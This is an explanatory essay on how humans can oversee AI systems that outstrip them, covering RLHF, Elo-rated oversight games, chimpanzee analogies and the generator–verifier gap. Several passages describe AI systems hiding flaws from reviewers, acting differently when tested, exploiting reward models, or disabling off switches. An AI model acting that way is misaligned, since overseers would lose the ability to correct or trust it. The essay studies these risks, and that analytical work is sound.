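# Human Oversight of AI Across Bounded and Unbounded Capability Gaps

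## What oversight and a capability gap mean

Human oversight of AI means that people evaluate what an AI system does and act on the result, which may mean correcting, retraining, restricting or switching off the system. Developers do this while they build a system, and the hospitals, companies and agencies that use it continue afterwards. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that all of this "bottoms out in human judgement", and that the human is fast becoming the weak link as AI outputs grow longer and more complex. This raises the question of what overseers can still do about an AI system that is far better than they are.

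How well people can oversee an AI system depends a good deal on the capability gap, which is how much better the system is than its overseer at the tasks that matter for overseeing it. The gap is bounded if it stops growing at some point and unbounded if it keeps growing as AI systems improve. Some people think that a sufficiently superior system makes human judgment irrelevant. Others think that some forms of oversight would work however large the gap, because checking finished work or cutting the power takes much less skill than doing the work.

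### Evaluating, stopping, retraining

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a hospital that uses AI to read head scans. A radiologist checks the AI's report on one patient and corrects it if it is wrong. If the tool keeps failing, the hospital can withdraw it. A developer who sees the error rate rise over several weeks may retrain the model. Gaube and colleagues call the radiologist's work real-time oversight and the developer's work systemic oversight.

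These acts have different requirements. Evaluating a report requires knowledge, since the radiologist has to see the bleed or learn of it some other way. Correcting the report requires the same knowledge, plus the authority to put the correction into effect. Stopping the tool requires a working switch and someone who reaches it in time, but it can require much less knowledge, since a hospital may withdraw a tool on suspicion alone. Retraining requires access to the model and many verdicts that are right often enough to push it in the intended direction.

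*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. A capability gap mostly reduces the overseer's knowledge. The other conditions can fail without a gap. Sterz and colleagues mention stop buttons that do nothing, which they call "pseudo-options", and a person whose mind wanders while watching an uneventful fleet of autonomous vehicles.

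Oversight is meaningful when it can change what the system does and those changes depend on whether the system's behaviour is good. Someone who presses a working stop button at random does not provide meaningful oversight, and neither does a skilled auditor whose reports nobody reads.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "oversight" more narrowly, distinguishing it from control. Control is what people do before or during operation to prevent failures, such as programming a hard limit or requiring a person to approve each action. Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of governance, through audits, incident reports, and liability for harm. It can prevent failures only by working through some control. Researchers on scalable oversight (methods meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system reliably) generally use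 "oversight" for both, and this wider sense fits the question of what people can still do.

The distinction is still useful, because the two fail for different reasons. Controlling a system by rules requires someone to specify in advance what it may not do, while controlling it by watching requires someone to understand what is happening and react before the harm. Nobody can do the latter for a car's fuel injection, which is too fast. Manheim and Homewood's more worrying example is a language model that changes the code of a complex system. Engineers can test the changes, but watching them being made achieves little, because often even the active developers do not understand their effects. Review after the fact does not depend on reacting in time, but someone must be able to detect the failure and repair the damage, as a bank can when it reverses a fraudulent payment. Manheim and Homewood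 conclude that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, and that the presence of a human in the loop does not by itself prove that a system is supervised.

Regulators have mostly not said which of these things they want. The EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems while the systems are in use. This duty starts in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, lists built-in limits that the system cannot override among appropriate oversight measures, which is control in Manheim and Homewood's terms. The OECD's AI principles, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, call for safeguards "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art", a standard so loose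 that it would be hard to violate. Developers' wording is also open to interpretation. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 makes it their first priority not to undermine "appropriate" human mechanisms for overseeing AI.

### How human judgment gets into a model

Retraining is the act through which human verdicts shape the system itself. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, then fine-tune it on good answers that people wrote. After that, people compare. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such picks the developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer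 A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, while penalising it for moving too far from the earlier version. Without the penalty, the model may learn to give answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

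One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows how a reward model depends on the rater. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma and another Cyril Ramaphosa, and the rater preferred Ramaphosa. A rater who didn't know the president had changed might well have picked Zuma, and the developers would still have fitted the reward model to that choice.

So the method needs people who can recognise a good answer, which is easier than writing one but still takes skill. It is less clear than one would expect how reliably raters can do this. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most of the major papers on the method did not report how often raters agreed with each other.

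Some training doesn't need human raters. In mathematics and programming, developers can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts forms of training into five levels. At L0, people judge each answer. At L1, they supply criteria that software can reuse. At L2, rewards come from sources that need no human evaluation, such as the model's own certainty or what happens in a simulated environment. At L3, the system also generates its own tasks, and L4 is an idealised loop in which model, rewards and tasks develop together. At the higher levels people make fewer judgments and each matters more, but even at L4 they may still set the objectives, the starting data and the safety limits.

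*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that good training depends on human oversight, so it cannot make further oversight unnecessary. If raters have become worse at judging, training on their preferences will reward whatever appeals to poor judges, and the next model will be harder for them to oversee.

### The gap belongs to a task

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the common picture of intelligence as a single scale on which AI is approaching or passing humans. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to weight them, so any formula for an overall score has an alternative that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They expect AI to be "strange" intelligence, superhuman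 at some things and subhuman at others, and liable even within one field to combine an insight no human would have with a mistake no human would make.

If they are right, we can't say how far a system is above us in general, only how far above us it is at a particular task. A fairly short list of tasks matters for oversight, such as hiding a flaw from a reviewer or persuading someone to ignore a warning. A system could be brilliant at chemistry and mediocre at deception. The reverse is also possible, so a few silly errors are poor evidence that people can safely supervise a system.

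Within one task, if two sides can compete at it, there is a standard way to put a number on the gap. Chess uses the Elo rating, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, apply it to games in which a stronger AI tries to get something past a weaker one. They rate each model twice, once as overseer and once as the system under oversight, since being good at one role need not mean being good at the other. If the weaker side is D points behind, its chance of winning is

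P(weaker side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

At a deficit of 400 points, the weaker side's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10), or 1 game in 11. At 800 points it wins 1 in 101, and at 1,200 points 1 in 1,001. The chance never reaches zero, but each further 400 points makes the odds ten times worse. (The formula is again the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with 400 Elo points equal to a difference of about 2.3 in reward.) Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, because a rating places a player relative to other players and has no natural zero or maximum.

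### When nobody can see how big the gap is

Most tasks don't allow systems to be measured through competition. For those tasks, evaluators usually write down the right answers and count how many the system gets, but this stops working at about the point where the system surpasses the evaluators. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, asks the reader to imagine testing chess programs in 1970 by having grandmasters grade their moves. For decades the grades would have tracked real strength. By the late 1990s they would have begun to mislead, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. Once every engine was better than every human, the grades would no longer have measured strength at all. We know how strong chess engines are only because they play each other.

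Medicine has no such tournament. If a system finds a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one, the scan will be labeled "healthy" and the system's answer marked wrong. Someone could check a year later whether the patient fell ill, but Manheim doubts that anyone will. Treatment recommendations are even harder to evaluate, because doctors would reject a superhuman recommendation that looked bad and never learn what it would have done.

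Shi and colleagues required the answer keys for their test sets to be at least 90% accurate. If a key were exactly 90% accurate, a system that answered every question correctly would score 90%, while one that gave the same answers as the experts, including their mistakes, would score 100%.

Measuring outcomes that anyone can check is one way to avoid this problem. For instance, accident counts show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, although Manheim points out that speed limits may be hiding how much safer they could be. In mathematics, *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) presents a test made of construction problems, in which a program verifies each submission and scores it against the best published result. Scores are not capped at the human record, so the test can also measure systems that surpass it. None of the nine models tested beat any of the 30 published records, but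 the scores still distinguished between the models.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, plan for the case where people can no longer write hard enough questions, confirm the reference answers or grade whole solutions. They have AI critics look for specific errors, and humans judge only whether each alleged error is real. A person who could not verify a 50-page proof may well be able to tell whether one step follows from the one before. An answer that survives this process may still contain errors that better critics would have found.

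### What could bound the gap

Physics or the cost of computation might stop AI systems from improving beyond some level, leaving people with a fixed deficit. How much this would help oversight depends on the size of that deficit. At 200 points, the overseer still wins about one game in four, but at 1,200 points the overseer almost always loses, even though the gap is still bounded.

A task can also saturate, meaning that beyond some point more general capability no longer improves performance. Engels and colleagues illustrate this with a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who goes first and says 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose. Among the language models they tested, ratings rose with general ability until the models found this strategy, and then levelled off. A person who has memorised those numbers plays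 as well as any machine can. But an oversight task might saturate at a level people cannot reach, in which case the gap would be bounded but the human overseer would remain behind.

The remaining possibility is that each new AI system is only slightly more capable than the one before, but the gap between people and the newest system grows without bound. People who find this hopeful are thinking of nested oversight, a chain in which each trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

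### Three claims about irrelevance

"Human judgment will become irrelevant" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A capability gap can mean that humans do no better than chance at telling a good output from a harmful one. Evaluation would then be useless, and so would any retraining that relied on it.

It can mean that **human input makes results worse**. This takes a much smaller gap. A person who is right 80% of the time can tell good outputs from bad ones, but will still make results worse by routinely overruling a system that is right 95% of the time. Sterz and colleagues note that people override accurate outputs out of distrust or overconfidence.

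Shi and colleagues compared groups of three people with Anthropic's Sonnet model on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. The groups were right where the model was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse happened on 15.5%, so always taking the human answer would lower accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. A perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would raise accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%, but nobody has found one yet. Across 260 set-ups, the best selection rule tried in each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. As the capability gap widens, the 12.7% should shrink, and if it reaches zero, even a perfect selection rule would gain nothing from asking people.

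It can also mean that **humans cannot enforce their decisions**. They know what they want the system to do, or stop doing, but cannot make it happen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that writers on "loss of control" rarely define control. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires sensing the situation, deciding, intervening, and having enough capacity to deal with obstacles. On this account, control comes in degrees and at different levels. A hospital may be unable to catch each of a tool's errors but still able to cancel the contract. The paper also argues that people can lose some control to AI far below superhuman level, so a failure to enforce decisions does not show that the capability gap is large.

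A chess player who overrules a modern engine will probably choose a worse move, but can still turn the engine off. Retraining is more vulnerable to a capability gap than overruling or stopping, because it requires both enforcement and discernment. Full access to a model's parameters is of little use to people whose judgments of its behaviour are no better than chance.

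## Arguments from the gap between humans and other species

Chimpanzees have no say in what humans do. They can't judge whether a logging plan is a good idea, and they can't stop the loggers. People who doubt that humans could oversee a far more capable AI often start from this comparison. Written out with its premises, the argument is:

1. Humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent.
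2. Advanced AI will stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees.
3. So humans will not be able to oversee advanced AI.

The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and uses gorillas. *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford Martin School's introduction to his book, says that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, "but we have cleverer brains". The fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on them, and our fate would depend in the same way on a machine with greater general intelligence than ours.

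In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used chimpanzees to argue that a large gap between AI and humans is possible. Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, had argued that AI could not rapidly improve itself far beyond us, partly because any intelligence depends on its environment and culture. Yudkowsky answered that this is equally true of chimpanzees and "didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps". No chimpanzee has built a rocket, but it doesn't follow that no human can reach the Moon. This is a good reply to the claim that a large gap is impossible, but it doesn't establish whether such a gap will open or what people could do about an AI that far beyond them.

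*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives more detail on how the gap might open. They argue that our ancestors crossed some threshold to general intelligence and that AI can probably cross one too. Human brains are only three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains, so a similar increase in model size might be enough, or it might take an entirely different architecture. They admit that nobody knows where the thresholds are.

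The last section described Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that intelligence has no single scale, which makes it hard to say what "stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees" means. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if one sibling is better at one thing and the other at two thousand things, it is silly to call them equal. That is a fair point, but for oversight it matters what the one thing is. Chimpanzees beat people on some tests of working memory, but this hasn't helped them, whereas control of our food supply would have.

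The argument also conflates chimpanzees' inability to understand what we are doing with their inability to make us stop. Most objections to the analogy apply to only one of these.

### Options the overseer has no concepts for

Yudkowsky's clearest illustration of the failure to understand is an example about humans in the MIRI essay, where he imagines showing the design of a modern air conditioner to someone in 1517. That person doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature, so they can't recognise the design as a good way to cool a house. Yudkowsky calls this "strong cognitive uncontainability", and he thinks that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar but much larger.

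He adds the qualification that the person can't recognise the solution before seeing the result. Once the machine is running, anyone can feel that the room is cooler. But the person from 1517 couldn't discover by standing in the room whether the machine does damage elsewhere. Many twentieth-century refrigerants harmed the ozone layer, and nobody in 1517 would have known to check for this.

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* is a much longer treatment. He supposes that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by these humans. He assumes this control works so that he can ask what the ants should use it for.

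In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. When a disease arrives, they keep working while the colonies die, because they have never studied anything beyond their tasks. In the second, humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they farm anteaters and release them there. The ants would be better off without humans, but nobody could explain an anteater farm to them, even afterwards.

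The next three memoirs describe humans under tighter rules. In one, the humans may study in their spare time but must act as before, so they identify the fungus and watch it spread. In another, they may only give information, and they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. In the third, they may act on their science, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They can steer a sick ant away from the others but can't develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

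The last two memoirs loosen the rules again. In one, humans may do anything except change the ant hill, so they fill the galaxy with laboratories for defending the hill. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. It decides, with some dissent, that certain ants would want to travel at close to the speed of light.

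The ants can approve only what they understand and lose the antifungal, or also approve what they don't understand, without being able to tell an antifungal from an anteater farm. Researchers who design limits for AI face a version of this choice. Conitzer is right that such limits make us give up more as the system gets more capable, but that doesn't make them impossible. The ants in the stricter memoirs die of a fungus that would have killed them without humans too, and some people would give up a great many benefits to keep control. Conitzer allows that we might settle for this, so long as we admit what we are giving up.

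His memoirs also depend on ants being unable to learn what a fungus is, whatever anyone does. If people, unlike ants, can learn such things, an AI could explain the antifungal before using it.

### Was the jump from apes to humans a one-off?

*Chimps, Humans, and AI*, by Vinding, argues most directly against the idea that AI will be to us what we are to chimpanzees. He attributes our advantage over chimpanzees to symbolic language and technology that accumulates over generations. Chimpanzees have neither, so he calls each a "zero-to-one" difference, and a species can go from zero to one only once. For example, we already have theories that predict the motion of the planets very accurately. An AI could make the predictions slightly better, but it couldn't repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

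These changes also came late. Early humans had roughly our potential to learn, but for most of our history we were not much more powerful than other apes. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas. Bob can do more because he has inherited the discoveries of millions of people and lives among institutions that let strangers cooperate, not because he is cleverer. On this view, greater intelligence is at best a partial explanation of why humans dominate chimpanzees, and an AI somewhat smarter than one person would not match what a whole society can do. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took several years and about a hundred thousand people, including some of the cleverest alive.

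The psychology behind this gap is still uncertain. Scientific American's *What Makes Humans Different Than Any Other Species* describes research on children and apes that traces language and culture to cooperation in small hunter-gatherer bands, and calls the account speculative.

But if the objection is right and culture made the difference, AI may be in a stronger position than the simple story about clever brains suggests. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written down, and better at coordinating. She does see one advantage for people, which is that much of Bob's power comes from what society lets him do. An AI that can't own property, hold office or sign contracts has less of that power, at least until people let it do those things.

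In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky answers that a machine may not need our culture. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, started from scratch and far surpassed the best humans in three days. Go has fixed rules and can be practised quickly, so this is weaker evidence about medicine or politics, where learning whether an idea works can take years. Yudkowsky also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online. The result suggests that a group's intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to its size.

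Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the idea that machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, while humans can and have whole sciences of minds. The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar point about a computer built around a star. He can calculate how much computing it could do, and he knows that signals between several such computers would take years to arrive.

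This is a good answer to the goldfish comparison, but it helps an overseer little, because an overseer usually has a particular question to answer. A doctor who knows that an AI obeys the laws of physics still doesn't know whether to follow the treatment it recommends.

Vinding also questions how much room there is above human ability. In chess, a beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, and the highest rating a human has reached is 2882. He cites estimates that perfect play would rate around 3600, only about 700 points higher. Whether other tasks have a similar ceiling depends on how far returns to intelligence diminish. Even if they do, a gap much smaller than the one between beginners and champions could still be hopeless for an overseer, since a chess player 700 points behind wins only about 1 game in 57.

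### Could people understand anything, given time?

Some people, most famously the physicist David Deutsch, go further and think that human understanding has no upper limit. Their view resembles a fact about computers. Beyond a quite simple design, any computer with enough time and memory can run any program that another can, so a faster machine only finishes sooner. Minds may be similar. No amount of teaching will get a chimpanzee through an algebra course, but a person with enough time, paper and software could follow any explanation. An AI would then be ahead of us only in speed and memory, and there would be no further jump like the one from chimpanzees to us.

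Yudkowsky thinks that generality comes in many degrees, and the MIRI essay illustrates this with methods for predicting coin flips. One method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is more general, because it learns. After M heads and N tails, it gives the chance of heads on the next flip as

P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

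After four heads and no tails, for example, the rule gives a 5/6 chance that the next flip will be heads. It adapts to a coin with any bias. But if the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, it settles on a 1/3 chance of heads, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts every flip correctly. Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction above the person, as a theoretical method that could learn any pattern a computer program can generate but needs more computation than any real machine could perform.

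Laplace's rule can't detect the pattern however many flips it is given, so the gap here is one of kind. But a supervisor who knew only Laplace's rule could still score the predictions, and after thirty flips it would be clear that the other forecaster had found a pattern. This kind of oversight doesn't require understanding the method, as long as the results arrive soon and anyone can read them.

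Conitzer suspects that there are things people could never understand, and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after developing it. However, they can calculate with it and test the answers, which is most of what an overseer would want. Nobody has described a useful idea that people could never understand, though we might not recognise one if we saw it.

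The bigger problem for oversight is the condition "given time". Suppose a reviewer can read 300 lines of code an hour, or 2,400 in a working day. AI agents that write 240,000 lines a day would need a hundred reviewers, even if every line were easy to understand. If the agents' output keeps growing and the number of reviewers doesn't, the share of the code that people can read falls towards zero.

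Long explanations have a similar problem. A person who judges each step correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, has less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000 steps without a mistake. Writing the steps down and checking them repeatedly helps, but takes more time. Being able to do something "in principle" is also a low standard. An ant's brain with enough external memory might count as a universal computer too, but that wouldn't make ants useful reviewers.

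A weaker version of the universality argument is more useful. An overseer only has to follow an explanation of an AI's plan, not discover the idea behind it, and people can follow many ideas they could never have invented, as most people who learn calculus do. This still requires the AI to give its real reasons, and those reasons must be short enough to explain. If an AI recommends one medical treatment over another because of the combined effect of millions of learned numbers, more time and patience won't help an overseer much in understanding why.

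### A sample of one

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post that discusses the MIRI essay, argues that humans and chimpanzees are a sample of one. If greater intelligence regularly led to dominance, we would expect the smartest animal in each region to dominate the others. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than the leopards that share their forests, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees have not reorganised the forest to prevent this. Grace makes the same point with elephants, which do not dominate gnats.

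One possible reply is that humans are the only animals above some important divide, so we can learn little from comparing animals below it. This is plausible, and the post's author also suspects that such a divide exists. But proponents of the analogy need a second divide somewhere above humans, and evidence for the first isn't evidence for the second. The author considers it an open question whether a second divide exists and has seen no good reason to be 90% confident that it does.

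Differences in intelligence among people don't settle the question either. Grace notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is far from domination. Yudkowsky would say we should expect this because all humans are "the same make and model of car", but an AI could have a different design.

One species can have power over another without understanding it. A leopard doesn't understand chimpanzee society and couldn't tell a wise chimpanzee from a foolish one, but it can kill either.

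A comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses the game of Chicken as a strategic example. Two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and if neither does, both die. If one driver visibly can't turn the wheel, the other's best move is to swerve, however clever they are. A government that was certain to shut down any AI system that failed an inspection might have similar leverage over a system that wanted to keep running. But the threat has to be real, and a much more capable system might find a way to disable the off switch or persuade someone to make an exception.

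### Chimpanzees did not build humans

Humans evolved from apes that had no plan for them, whereas AI developers choose what a model learns from and which answers to reward, and can stop training when they don't like the result. Commenters on the forum post *Are We Their Chimps?* cite this difference as a reason to doubt the analogy. Bostrom also considers it important, and the Oxford Martin School text says our one advantage is that "we get to make the first move".

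Humans can experiment on AI models in ways that chimpanzees never could on humans, and this is a large advantage. A developer can copy a model, give it the same prompt a thousand times, then change one word and try again. A developer can also test many versions of a model and release only the friendliest. People can look at a model's internal numbers too, although they understand only some of what they find.

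Making something doesn't guarantee that it will obey you, however. A commenter on *Are We Their Chimps?* compares us to humanity's gods, who have had mixed success in getting humans to do what they want. Developers create a modern model by setting up a training process that produces a huge collection of numbers, rather than by designing it as engineers design a bridge. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* observes that attempts to build AI in more comprehensible ways have lagged far behind. Testing also has limits, since someone has to judge the answers, and a system that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each.

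The advantage is also greatest early on, while the gap is small. If AI systems design their successors, people will have trained only a distant ancestor of the system they are trying to oversee. Conitzer considers using a less capable AI to help with a superintelligent one. He expects that it would understand how things look to the superintelligence only slightly better than we do, but thinks some help is better than none.

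His ant story largely survives this objection, because he has already granted the ants everything that good design could give them. Their humans are loyal, and the ants still don't know what to ask for. Design does change the balance of power, because people can build in an off switch, limit what a system can access, and refuse to install it where they couldn't remove it.

The main claim of *Are We Their Chimps?* is more optimistic. It holds that an AI with enough capability and knowledge would identify with humans and protect them, as the primatologist Jane Goodall did with chimpanzees. That may be right, but the chimpanzees did not oversee Goodall. They were lucky that she protected them, and they had no means of replacing her if she hadn't.

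### When the comparison would hold

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises several ways the book says a machine could surpass us. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all. It is the only one of the three that Bostrom explains by comparison with animals.

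Someone overseeing a very fast but otherwise human-like AI is more like a person who wakes up for one day each month while everyone else carries on as usual, or a slow chief executive with a very fast staff. Unlike a chimpanzee, they could understand any single development, but they would still lose track within a few days of their own time. Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so the difference may not remain one of speed alone.

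Conitzer describes a possible bounded gap in which AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could divide up the subjects and, with a lot of effort, still contribute usefully to decisions. He doubts that AI's limit is so low, given how recently humans appeared. If the gap has no bound, people could end up nearly as lost as the ants even if they could grasp every idea, because each decision would need more study than they had time for.

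People would be as unable to judge an AI as ants are to judge us only if the AI had harmful options that people could not recognise in time, either from the results or with the help of explanations and other AI systems. People would be as powerless as chimpanzees only if the AI could also do without the electricity, chips and permissions that people control, or get them against people's wishes. A system could meet the first condition long before the second. People could then still switch it off, but would have no reliable way of telling when they should.

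## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

People may be able to oversee a system far more capable than they are if judging its work takes much less skill than doing it. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generator–verifier gap. Suppose an AI designs bridges that no engineer could have designed. If an engineer can still confirm in a day that a design will stand up, how clever the AI is doesn't matter for oversight. If confirming this takes as much insight as designing the bridge, engineers will become unable to check the AI's designs at about the time they can no longer match them.

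### Hard to find, easy to check

The clearest examples come from mathematics. To find two primes whose product is 8,051, you can try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and you will rule out 22 primes before reaching 83. If someone tells you the answer is 83 × 97, you can check the product with one multiplication.

The difference is enormous for longer numbers. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged people to factor them. Factoring the 250-digit number in 2020 took computing that would have kept a single processor core busy for about 2,700 years, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). In September 2026 an engineer named Eric Lu factored the 260-digit number, which a member of the earlier team had expected to take about three times as much computing. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting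 encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* points out that anyone can confirm his result with one division. Checking it by hand means multiplying two 130-digit numbers, which takes 16,900 single-digit multiplications and many additions. That is tedious, but the work is the same whether the factors came from a person or from a superintelligence.

Problems like this belong to a class called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For the question "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?", the evidence is 83. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without any evidence. Most computer scientists believe some NP problems are not in P, but nobody has proved it, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's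 *P vs NP* explains. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard either.

The institute's own example also shows a limit. A university has to pick 100 of 400 students for a dormitory, and the dean has a list of pairs who must not both get in. A clerk can check a proposed selection by comparing its 4,950 pairs with the list. But nobody knows of any short evidence that would always let the clerk confirm a colleague's claim that no acceptable selection exists. A claim that a program has a bug can be checked like a proposed selection, since someone can point to the line. Before running the program, though, an overseer wants to know that it has no bugs, which is more like the colleague's claim.

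### A program that halts

John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, thinks that people who generalize from NP are relying on a biased sample. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so they can conclude only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

His counterexample is about programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But no procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program halts. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, roughly as follows. Suppose someone had written such a checker. You could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will halt, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong about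 this program, so a checker that is always right can't exist.

One commenter on Wentworth's post suggests that factoring makes a better counterexample. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also provides the primes, the check is easy. So how hard an answer is to check depends partly on what information comes with it.

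### Asking again

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that an overseer doesn't have to judge every program. Suppose the overseer asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. The overseer can just say "try again". Christiano compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It may be hard to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but the overseer can ask for a taller one.

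An overseer loses little by rejecting answers they can't check when the ones they can check are nearly as good. This is usually true when checking whether a program halts, because a programmer can nearly always use loops with a fixed limit. Another commenter gives a similar example from websites. HTML, the code behind web pages, is hard to verify as harmless, so most sites accept only a simpler format from visitors, who lose some formatting options, though hardly any of them mind.

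However, asking repeatedly gives bad answers more chances to get through. Let g be the share of attempts that are good, a the chance that the overseer accepts a good one, and b the chance that the overseer accepts a bad one. The share of accepted answers that are good is

ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

If 10% of attempts are good, and the overseer accepts half of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones, then 85% of accepted answers are good, and it takes about 17 attempts to get an accepted answer. If the overseer instead accepts 10% of the bad ones, only 36% of accepted answers are good. A stricter standard makes accepted answers more reliable only if it cuts the acceptance rate for bad answers by a larger factor than the rate for good ones. If it divides both rates by ten, the overseer has to check ten times as many attempts for each accepted answer, and the accepted answers are no more reliable. An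 overseer may also reject every good answer, as Conitzer's ants did with the antifungal.

Wentworth doubts that b would stay small. A system trying to get something past the overseer will look for flaws that the overseer can't see, and a more capable system will find more of them. He thinks reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing a problem meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that nobody would be competent to write papers under that threat either, and that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation useful. That seems right for ordinary work, where a company can fix a bug after discovering it, but it is much less reassuring about a flaw that does irreversible damage the first time.

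Christiano would also split the work as Marro and colleagues do, with AI systems finding flaws and people only confirming them. He looked at results from a competition for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. Wentworth replies that we would mostly miss flaws that nobody can recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Christiano responds that people can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to recognise, and that anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

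This is a good way to settle whether a particular flaw exists. But another commenter asks why people should believe that no flaws remain once the AI stops pointing them out. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is one attempt to give people a reason to believe it.

### Can people check alignment research?

Developers would like AI to do much of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that AI progress does not enable people to reliably evaluate harder tasks. He would therefore have AI systems help with the evaluation, starting with assistants trained only on tasks that people can evaluate alone. He admits that it gets hard to know when to trust an assistant whose work people can't check.

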